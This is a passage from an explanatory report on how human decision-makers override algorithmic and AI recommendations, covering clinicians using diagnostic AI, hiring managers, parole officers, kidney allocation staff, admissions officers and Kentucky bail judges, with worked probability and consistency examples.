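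Giving humans the final say can also improve accuracy. Khosravi and Huo contrast the medical results with a programming test designed for collaboration, in which an AI agent alone completed 0.67% of tasks, programmers alone 18.89% and the two together 31.11%. The AI was far weaker than the programmers on that test, which fits the pattern in Vaccaro's review, where the losses came from tasks on which the algorithm was stronger.

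### Advice that never reached the decision

A doctor who never consults the AI loses the benefit of its advice without overriding anything. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the GPT-5.4 assistant any messages. They consulted it in 222 cases and sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Plans that physicians wrote with AI scored well above the rest. Wu and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory, because the physicians who chose to consult the AI may have been more skilled or may have consulted it on different kinds of case.

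Physicians who did consult the assistant often left its good recommendations out of their plans. They may have considered and rejected a recommendation, skimmed past it, or thought it too obvious to write down. A chat transcript doesn't show which happened, and only the first is an override of the kind bail judges make.

The two trials that used Goh's cases suggest that doctors lose some of the accuracy the AI offers because they don't ask it. In the first, physicians decided whether to consult GPT-4 and what to ask it. In the second, every clinician was supposed to paste in the whole case, and received a full analysis. Unassisted scores and the AI's own scores were nearly the same in both trials, but researchers found a benefit from assistance only in the second. Everett and colleagues credit the design of their tool. Experience may also have contributed, since 32% of participants in the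 first trial were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 8% in the second.

Other studies made sure that doctors saw the advice. Chen and colleagues had physicians answer before seeing RareLens's output and then let them revise. At the screening step, the physicians corrected 49.8% of their wrong answers and changed 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after seeing the AI's advice in 35.4% to 47.2% of cases, depending on the physician. The AI was surely wrong too in some of the cases that physicians left uncorrected. But assisted physicians could not have been so much less accurate than RareLens unless they had also kept wrong answers after seeing right ones.

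Doctors discount advice selectively, however. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary-care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented cases and then saw an AI's recommendations. They kept their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases, where they knew less. The share of plans that matched published guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% for specialist cases. Revisions improved a plan's rating in 25.5% of cases and lowered it in 3.0%.

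### Giving the AI too little weight

The most detailed explanation of why doctors reject good advice comes from an experiment with professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked, such as the patient's history. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

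The AI's predictions were accurate enough to be useful. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, the AI was better than 78% of the 227 radiologists at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, and its estimated probabilities had smaller errors than those of 90% of them. The chest X-ray reads that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed come from the same research project, so the two studies should not count as separate confirmations.

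Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's prediction with their own judgement. The first was underweighting, meaning they moved too little towards the AI's estimate. Rajpurkar calls this "automation neglect".

We can see the effect of underweighting by writing probabilities as odds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and a probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. If a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the evidence, and two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are the product of the separate odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

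log-odds of disease = log-odds from the doctor's evidence + *w* × log-odds from the AI's evidence

The weight *w* is 1 for someone who gives the AI full weight and 0 for someone who ignores it.

Suppose the doctor's own evidence implies a 30% chance of disease and the AI's evidence implies 90%. The log-odds are ln(3/7) = −0.85 and ln(9) = 2.20. With full weight on both, they sum to 1.35, a probability of 79%. A doctor who gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.3 adds only 0.66, so the sum is −0.19 and the probability is 45%. If the doctor treats patients whose risk is above 50%, any weight below 0.39 on the AI's evidence reverses the decision.

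Among 100 patients with this combination of evidence, about 79 have the disease. The doctor overrides the AI for all 100 and is right about 21 of them. In the notation of the first section, *q* is 0.21, far below the 0.5 above which overrides improve accuracy. The doctor was right to have doubts, since 79% is well below the AI's 90%, but gave them too much weight.

Underweighting the AI's prediction doesn't always change a decision. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk is above 10% will order one whether the estimate is 45% or 79%. Underweighting does harm mostly when the correct probability and the doctor's probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold for action.

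Rajpurkar also reported that AI advice helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and that it did harm when the AI was uncertain. Underweighting fits the first result, because even a fraction of a confident estimate can move an undecided doctor in the right direction. It doesn't explain the harm, because in the example above an AI estimate of 50% has log-odds of zero and should leave the doctor's view unchanged, whatever weight it gets.

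### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists' second mistake, which economists call *correlation neglect*, was to treat the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. A radiologist's assessment and an AI's prediction from the same X-ray will often be based on the same shadow. If both indicate a high risk, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were based on different evidence.

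The correct way to combine two estimates therefore depends on what evidence they share. Consider again the doctor at 30% and the AI at 90%. Suppose first that the doctor's evidence is all in the chart and the AI has already taken it into account. The AI's estimate then includes the doctor's reasons for doubt, so the correct answer is 90%. A doctor who treats the two estimates as independent counts those reasons twice and arrives at 79%.

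Now suppose the AI has used only the X-ray, while the doctor has considered everything in the X-ray and also knows something that makes the disease unlikely. The doctor's 30% already includes the AI's evidence, so the correct estimate is 30%. Treating the estimates as independent again gives 79%, which this time leads the doctor to treat a patient who probably isn't ill.

| What the doctor and the AI share | Correct probability | Doctor who assumes independence, full weight on the AI | Doctor who assumes independence, weight of 0.3 |
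|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 79% | 45% |
| The AI has already used all the doctor's evidence | 90% | 79% | 45% |
| The doctor has already used all the AI's evidence | 30% | 79% | 45% |

With a threshold of 50%, the doctor in the last column makes the wrong decision in the first two rows and the right one in the third, where underweighting happens to cancel the double-counting. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would therefore correct some decisions and make others wrong. To do better, doctors would need to know what information the AI had used, which they can't learn from a probability alone.

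Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, develop the idea into a general theory:

benefit of AI advice = value of the information it adds − loss from combining it badly

For a perfect reasoner, the second term is zero, so accurate advice never does harm on average. For someone who neglects correlation, the result depends on the overlap, which Amin and colleagues define as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With little overlap, the person double-counts little and the advice helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse because the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of the new information, while a stronger AI makes them better. With a large overlap, giving the person the AI's advice is never the best option. The person should decide alone if the AI is weak, and the AI should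 decide alone if it is strong.

In this model, if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best at any level of overlap. This result follows largely from the assumption that people keep making the same mistake. Amin and colleagues conclude that it matters whether people can learn to use AI better. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that, unless radiologists can correct the two mistakes, the best arrangement would assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

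A chatbot can agree with a clinician because it has seen her answer. Everett and colleagues compared GPT-4's suggestions before and after it saw the clinician's answer. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it analysed the case first, and 48% of the time when the input included her answer, despite instructions to disregard it. A clinician who treats this agreement as an independent second opinion is partly counting her own opinion twice.

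Wu and colleagues found something similar when one AI model reviewed another's plan. Models improved plans from a different company's model by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than they improved their own, presumably because models from different companies share fewer errors. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more than whether it came from a different company. Adding a reviewer did not always help, and a badly ordered team could do worse than its best member, so giving a reviewer the final say can reduce accuracy even when the reviewer is an AI.

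### Losing faith after an error

Underweighting, whatever its cause, is algorithm aversion as defined in the first section. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who introduced the term in 2015, identified one cause in a series of experiments. They asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do in the program, and to choose whether a bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

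Doctors who work with an AI every day will see it make mistakes, so the same reaction could lead them to reject good advice. Chen and colleagues suggest algorithm aversion and *anchoring* (staying too close to a first impression) as reasons why physicians with RareLens did so much worse than RareLens alone, but they measured neither. They suggest anchoring because the physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

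Doctors can also underweight advice from an AI they like. After the trial by Everett and colleagues, 99% of participants said they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning, up from 91% before it, and nearly all had enjoyed working with the tool. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so doctors in general may be less enthusiastic. But the radiologists could have made their errors without disliking algorithms. Seeing a model's full record might change the mind of a doctor who lost faith in it after one bad mistake, but it won't help a doctor who trusts the model and doesn't realise that its prediction already takes into account the shadow she sees on the X-ray.

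### What the tests leave out

In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors drew on results like these to argue that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical tasks, and perhaps many, by 2030. They also think human oversight is likely to make the AI's performance worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Two of the co-authors are Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla, the chief executive of Curai Health (Advisory Board, 2026).

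John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right, but that doesn't show that physicians make the AI's decisions more accurate. The main objection about accuracy is that the tests leave out information real clinicians have, and that the scoring may favour the AI.

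Agarwal and colleagues found that contextual information made radiologists more accurate, and the reads in Khosravi and Huo's table show a similar pattern. When radiologists could see the patient's history, the gap between them and the AI was roughly 28% smaller in one design and 39% smaller in the other, though the AI stayed ahead in both. But in practice, a clinician can also examine the patient, ask questions and notice changes since the last visit, which an AI that has only the image would miss.

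A related weakness of written cases is that somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and decided which facts to mention. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their study assumed this work was already done. They add that language models are trained on text that includes cases written in the same style, which may give the AI an advantage it would not have with a real patient.

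This criticism applies less to the cases in *First, do NOHARM*, because the original specialists also answered from the record without seeing the patient. However, Wu and colleagues added details where a case was unclear, and the physicians in the study could not search the rest of the chart as they would at work. The result applies best to written consultations about puzzling problems that are seldom urgent, and Wu and colleagues say it may not extend to hospital patients or routine visits.

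The scoring in *First, do NOHARM* is more open to criticism. Wu and colleagues compiled the list of possible actions from suggestions by eight language models, so a good idea that occurs only to a human may earn no credit. The program that compares each plan with the list is also strict about omissions. For a simple urinary infection, a complete plan includes a urine test, a suitable antibiotic and advice about when to come back. A physician can lose points for not writing down advice they would give aloud, which a language model will usually include.

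Wu and colleagues gave the physicians and the models nearly identical instructions to be thorough. They also checked the scoring program against three physicians, and its scores matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another's. This check shows that the program applies the list correctly, but not that a plan with more items on the list leads to better care. The ratings also leave out financial cost, and Bergamaschi and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did, which made care considerably more expensive.

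The study by Bergamaschi and colleagues has similar problems. Most of them work at Google, and they used one of Google's Gemini models to give the advice and another to grade the plans. More than half of their cases came from hospital or specialist medicine, which primary-care physicians don't normally practice. They also point out that physicians tend to write short notes about what matters most. Some of the improvement from 50.5% to 70.0% may therefore be due to plans being written out more fully.

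However, none of this explains the results for X-rays and melanoma. In those studies the clinician and the AI each gave a probability, and the score depended only on how close it was to the recorded diagnosis. A longer answer could not earn more points, yet the assisted clinicians still scored worse than the AI in all six settings. The X-ray and melanoma studies are more open to the objection about missing information, while the consultation studies come closer to real clinical questions but have more debatable scoring. Assisted clinicians did worse than the AI in both kinds of study, so neither flaw alone is likely to explain the whole gap.

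### Evidence from consultations and clinics

A few studies come closer to ordinary practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians conducted simulated consultations instead of reading a finished summary. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 consultations without AI (65%) and in 105 of 140 with it (75%). After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the improvement was 12.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 22.6. AI advice can therefore help even when physicians have to gather the facts themselves, at least in simulations.

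In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, one of the researchers behind *First, do NOHARM*, responded to the *JAMA* essay with a warning from medicine's decades of work on improving quality. People in that field distinguish the process of care, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, from the outcome, such as whether the patient recovered. Nearly all the scores in this section measure diagnoses or plans, and a better plan may not make a patient noticeably healthier.

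Bergamaschi and colleagues describe two studies of essentially the same AI system in working primary-care clinics. The first, a quality-improvement project, reported fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment when clinicians had the system. The second, a trial that randomised groups rather than individual patients, found better documentation and treatment plans, but no statistically significant reduction in the share of patients whose treatment had failed within 14 days. Many primary-care patients recover whatever the doctor does, so a trial can easily miss a real benefit of this kind. Alternatively, the better plans may have had little effect on patients' health.

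Bergamaschi and colleagues also cite a study in real outpatient clinics in which physicians produced more practical and cost-effective plans than a conversational AI. That result supports the view that clinicians know things about patients and local services that a test on paper leaves out. But it compares physicians with an AI, while the two studies of the primary-care system compare clinicians with and without AI advice. To measure how a clinician's final say affects patients, a study in a real clinic would also have to estimate how the same patients would have fared if the clinic had followed every AI recommendation.

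## Overrides and consistency in parole, hiring, transplants and admissions

Bail judges and doctors are often less accurate when they override an algorithm. Even overrides that leave accuracy unchanged can make decisions less consistent, because two officials who read the same score and file may decide differently. One may be stricter, or they may give weight to different facts.

Suppose a benefits office has 100 applications with the same score, and the rule recommends approving all of them. Eighty of those recommendations are right. Two officials, working separately, review all 100 files. Each overrides 20 recommendations, 10 of them correctly.

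| | Files | Official A overrides | Official B overrides | Both override | The officials disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule is right | 80 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| Rule is wrong | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 28 |

Each official corrects ten of the rule's errors and reverses ten of its correct decisions, so both are 80% accurate, the same as the rule. But the decision for 28 of the 100 applicants now depends on which official handles the case. The overlap between the officials' overrides in the table is roughly what we would expect if they chose them independently.

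An institution can measure this kind of noise without knowing the right answers. When two officials disagree about a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 28 of 100 files, they make at least 28 errors between them, an average error rate of at least 14%. The check avoids the problem of selective labels, because nobody has to learn how a rejected applicant would have turned out. However, it misses cases where both officials make the same error, as they do on six other files in the example.

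Few institutions give the same file to two people, so researchers usually have to compare officials who handle similar cases.

### Hiring managers who make exceptions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Candidates answered a long online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm then rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire anyone they preferred.

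Hoffman and colleagues judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the firms paid for several weeks of training, so early departures were expensive. After a location adopted the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer than they otherwise would have.

To measure how often managers overruled the test, the researchers counted every pair in which a manager hired the lower-rated applicant and left the higher-rated one unhired:

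exception rate = number of such pairs ÷ largest number possible with the same applicants and jobs

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of four greens, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum is 16, which would occur if the manager hired both reds ahead of the other eight applicants. The exception rate is therefore 4 out of 16, or 25%, close to the real average of 22%.

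Managers differed a good deal in how many exceptions they made, even at the same location and with similar applicants. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that hires would stay about 15% longer in a firm whose managers were at the 10th percentile for exceptions than in one whose managers were at the 90th.

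A manager might make many exceptions because they have private information, such as an impressive interview, which should lead to better hires. They might also do so because they favour applicants for irrelevant reasons or misread them, which leads to worse hires. If private information were the only reason, managers who made more exceptions would have hired better people than their colleagues did. They hired worse people, so Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many of the exceptions came from bias or mistakes.

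The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. However, the result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often. They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager had passed over and who were hired there in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

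Managers might also have accepted shorter job tenure to get faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who overrode often with managers who overrode less, so their result doesn't directly estimate how well the algorithm would do alone, and a few well-chosen overrides may still improve on it. They also warn against extending the result to skilled jobs or teamwork, where an interviewer may learn more that a questionnaire misses. The managers in these firms generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their own mistakes.

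### Parole officers who change the supervision level

A parole officer's override changes how closely the state watches someone after prison. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. A risk score from 1 to 10 determined the recommended level of supervision: standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8 and specialised for 9 and 10. Officers could choose a different level.

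Assamidanov and Powell focused on 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a cut-off. Officers overrode the recommended supervision level in 26% of these cases. One table in the paper shows 1,254 overrides towards lighter supervision (15% of cases) and 941 towards stricter supervision (11%). Another table conflicts with it on which direction was more common, but the group averages fit only the first. The override rate for all parolees may be lower, since either level is easier to justify when a score is near the cut-off.

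People with the same score therefore got different treatment. Officers put 17% of parolees with a score of 5 under stricter supervision than the standard level, and gave 18% of those with a score of 9 a lighter level than the recommended one. These figures alone can't show how much of the variation was noise and how much came from officers knowing something relevant.

Of the whole group, 61% were arrested again within three years. The rearrest rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower after an override towards stricter supervision than for comparable parolees whose officers followed the recommendation. After an override towards lighter supervision, the rate did not clearly differ. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers directed supervision to people who benefited from it and saved effort on others without increasing crime.

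This doesn't show that officers predicted risk more accurately than the score. If an officer correctly identifies a dangerous man and close supervision keeps him out of trouble, the man's record will look the same as that of a harmless man supervised needlessly. Researchers can't judge a prediction from the outcome when the decision may have changed that outcome.

The officers may also have chosen people who were less likely to be arrested anyway. Parolees moved to stricter supervision were about a year older than those whose officers followed the score, and had slightly fewer past felony arrests (5.1 on average, against 5.6). But they had more past arrests for violence (1.3 against 0.9), so officers may have been thinking about how serious a new crime would be. The study's outcome is any new arrest, whether for shoplifting or murder. Assamidanov and Powell adjusted for these differences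 and still found fewer arrests. They argue that officers pick people with a higher risk of reoffending, which would make the true benefit larger, but that assumes the officers were good at recognising risk.

Even if stricter supervision caused the whole reduction, the officers' judgement may have contributed nothing to it. Georgia might have prevented just as many arrests by lowering the score cut-offs until the same number of additional people received stricter supervision. To test this, a study would need to compare the people officers chose with an equal number chosen by score, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail.

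### Kidneys offered out of order

The algorithms used in hiring and parole predict outcomes, but the one that ranks American patients for a donated kidney mostly applies a policy about who should come first. Departing from its ranking can therefore be unfair even when the transplant goes well.

For each kidney from a deceased donor, a computer ranks eligible patients, mainly by waiting time, with adjustments for factors such as distance and priority for children. An *organ procurement organisation*, the body that recovers organs in a region, then offers the kidney to the patients' hospitals in that order. But the organisation's staff can abandon the list at any point and offer the kidney to a hospital they expect to accept it. That hospital may give it to any of its patients, and the hospitals that were skipped may never learn that the kidney was available. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025)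 reported that a man named Marcus, who had waited nearly a decade, was first in line for a perfectly matched kidney that went to someone 3,557 places below him.

These departures used to be rare. About 1 in 45 transplanted organs of all kinds went out of order in 2018, and nearly 1 in 5 did in 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026). For kidneys, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) counted 328 in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, which was 22.6% of that year's transplants from deceased donors. The share has since fallen, from 20.2% in the year to October 2024 to 16.8% in the following year, according to He, Thomas and Reed.

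A patient's chance of being skipped depends partly on which organisation handles the kidney. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* reports that in 2022 and 2023 the share of kidneys placed out of order ranged from 0% at some organisations to 43% at others. Donors and distances differ between regions, but the range is wide for organisations that are supposed to follow one national list.

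Because most donors give two kidneys, Yu and colleagues could separate the quality of the organ from the decision to skip. They found 4,313 donors with one kidney placed in order and the other out of order. The two groups of recipients differed considerably.

| Recipients | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis, for those who had started it | 4.7 | 2.7 |
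| Transplant before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Median hours the kidney spent in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |

Some of these differences follow directly from not keeping to the list's order. The list puts people who have waited longest near the top, so anyone far down it who receives a kidney will usually have spent less time on dialysis. But the list doesn't favour men or people with private insurance, and both groups gained when its order wasn't followed. After adjusting for differences between recipients, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the patients or their kidneys survived. That comparison leaves out the patients who were skipped and went on waiting.

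### Whether skipping the list saves kidneys

People who defend skipping the list say that giving a kidney to the wrong patient is better than discarding it. Neergaard (2026) reports in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* that about 1 in 5 donated organs go unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. Jesse Schold, a co-author of the paired-kidney study, told CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, that staff who skip the list are "just trying to find a home" for a kidney. *Fixing a Mismatch* (2025) defends the practice for older kidneys in particular, arguing that staff can waste hours offering them to distant hospitals that will decline, and that the delay can make the kidneys unusable.

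This is a good reason to skip the list for a kidney that many hospitals have already refused. But only a third of the kidneys placed out of order in 2022 and 2023 had been declined 100 or more times, a common definition of "hard to place". Staff have also been leaving the list sooner. In the paired cases, the median place at which they first left it fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. The other kidney from each of these donors had been placed in the normal way, so the donor's health is unlikely to explain why staff left the list.

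The second kidney may still have been harder to place. In the paired cases, 58% of the kidneys placed out of order were right kidneys, whose shorter vein can make surgery more difficult. The second kidney had also been in storage longer by the time the first had a recipient. Yu and colleagues can therefore rule out differences between donors, but not every difference between the two kidneys.

National trends give little support to the argument that out-of-order transplants rescue kidneys that would otherwise be discarded. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), a law firm's summary of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, notes that the proportion of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, while out-of-order transplants increased almost ninefold. Hospitals then used a larger share of kidneys in the year when out-of-order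 placement declined, as He and colleagues found. Neither trend is conclusive. Procurement organisations were recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors during the first period, so discards might have risen even more without out-of-order transplants. Several rules changed during the second period.

Better records of why staff depart from the list would help to distinguish attempts to save a kidney that might otherwise go unused from decisions made for convenience. By 2024, "other" was the most common category of reason hospitals gave for refusing a kidney before staff left the list in the paired cases. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out-of-Sequence Kidney Allocation*, found no standardised data on why the kidneys that reached their Wisconsin hospital had been allocated out of sequence.

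Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon and another co-author of the paired study, said in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026) that hardly anyone disputes the need for some kind of rescue route. People disagree about who decides when to use it. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes giving older local patients priority for older kidneys, which would make a common exception part of the list. HRSA, the agency that oversees the transplant system, reported in *A Year in Review* (2026) that a federal working group had drafted a fast-track procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, which officials were reviewing in January 2026. A written exception could save the same kidneys while treating patients in different regions alike.

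### Two equally good scores for one applicant

An algorithm's consistency depends on an institution choosing one model and keeping it. Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. If officials follow whichever score they see, a person's result may depend on an arbitrary choice by the model's developers. An official with final authority might prevent these differences in scores from changing the result.

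*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission and expressed it as a score from 1 to 10. Both models used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on one past year of applications and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see.

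The two models were similarly accurate but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, with an average gap of about 1.5 points across all applicants. They disagreed most often in the middle of the range. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, so Lee and colleagues could compare applicants whose officers saw the higher score with those whose officers saw the lower one.

Seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues conclude that which model produced the score had little effect on the officers' decisions, and that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point.

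One percentage point is not negligible at a university that admits so few people. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4% got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one point would improve their chances by a quarter. The experiment shows that officers did not simply follow the score, but it could have missed an effect that mattered to some applicants.

Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers considered the score and sensibly discounted small differences or hardly looked at it. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, never as a recommendation, and officers also had essays and letters to read. Officials who get a firm recommendation and little else might behave differently.

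The experiment also does not show how much noise the officers added themselves, since an office that ignored the score and admitted people by lottery would pass this test perfectly. To measure this noise, the university would have to give the same application to separate readers and count how often they disagreed, as in the benefits office example.

### When variation is worth having

Applying a rule consistently has little value if the rule is wrong. Until October 2024, the formula that grades donated kidneys in the United States gave a kidney a worse grade if the donor was Black or had hepatitis C. Every hospital saw the same grade for a given kidney. When the national transplant network removed both factors, the number of kidneys in the best grade rose by 144% for Black donors and by 989% for donors with hepatitis C, He and colleagues found. A surgeon who disregarded the old grades would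 have looked inconsistent beside colleagues who trusted them, but may well have made better decisions.

A consistent rule also makes its errors against the same people every time. If the rule in the benefits example wrongly rejected 20 people, instead of wrongly approving 20, and they all shared some unusual circumstance, none of them would ever get the benefit. Either official would approve half of them, but would also get ten decisions wrong that the rule got right. Someone who thinks it worse to shut the same people out permanently than to spread errors around might accept that tradeoff. But a consistent error is easier to find and can be corrected for everyone at once, if somebody is looking for it.

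Some variation reflects real differences between cases. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* (2026) considers hospitals that pass over their own higher-ranked patients for a kidney. It hypothesizes that doctors do this when they judge that the skipped patients would benefit from waiting for a better kidney, while the recipient needs one now. If so, doctors could rightly make different decisions for two patients next to each other on the list, and a researcher who saw only the list would mistake the difference for noise.

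Having a second official read the same files can help show whether the first official's exceptions rest on facts in those files. If they do, the second official should often make the same exceptions. If the second official rarely does, the first was probably responding to something other than the cases.

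## How uneven overriding produces unequal treatment

When officials disagree about whom to make an exception for, one group may be affected more than another. Two groups can get the same recommendations but different decisions if officials follow the recommendations more often for one group.

Suppose an algorithm recommends leniency for 100 people in each of two groups. Officials follow the recommendation for 80 people in Group 1 and 65 in Group 2. Following the algorithm in every case would have produced no disparity, since all 200 people would have received leniency. In the final decisions, the groups' leniency rates differ by 15 percentage points, and anyone who audited only the algorithm would miss this disparity.

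Uneven overriding can produce unequal treatment even if no official treats the groups differently. Suppose Judge A follows 85% of recommendations and Judge B follows 60%, whichever group the person belongs to. If most people in Judge A's district belong to Group 1 and most in Judge B's belong to Group 2, recommendations will be followed more often for Group 1 across the two districts.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
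|---|---|---|
| Judge A (follows 85%) | 68 lenient decisions out of 80 | 17 out of 20 |
| Judge B (follows 60%) | 12 out of 20 | 48 out of 80 |
| Total | 80 out of 100 | 65 out of 100 |

The court would have to bring the two judges' override rates closer together. Telling Judge B to ignore group membership would not help, because Judge B already ignores it. If every judge followed 80% of recommendations for Group 1 and 65% for Group 2, the totals would be the same, but the court would need a different remedy.

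### A recommendation without a new score

Courts usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one changes decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used the timing to measure the effect of the recommendation alone.

From March 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers scored defendants with a 12-question checklist, mostly about their criminal records. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An officer described each case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level, but not the exact score. In June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for everyone at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the score.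 Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of cases. After the law took effect, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points (roughly 50%) relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk, who had nearly the same score but got different recommendations. The table shows the percentage-point difference in their rates of lenient bail, and the same difference at the boundary between low and moderate risk.

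| Boundary | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high (label and recommendation differ) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low/moderate (only the label differs) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Before the law, the 6.5-point difference came from the "high risk" label and from the higher rate of felony convictions among defendants just above the boundary. Both factors remained after the law, so the additional 6.2 points are an estimate of the recommendation's effect. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

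But the law also made it compulsory to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points may therefore come from judges who had not previously heard the level. Albright used the low/moderate boundary to correct for this, because the recommendation is the same on both sides of it. Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. So:

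effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the "high risk" label

The label's effect is at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.80), so the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This range is the source of Albright's main result, that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary. The range doesn't include sampling error, which is considerable because the pre-law data cover less than three months.

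A simpler check supports the result. Even without a risk level, judges could tell that people with no risk factors who were accused of minor offences were low risk. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Who takes the blame

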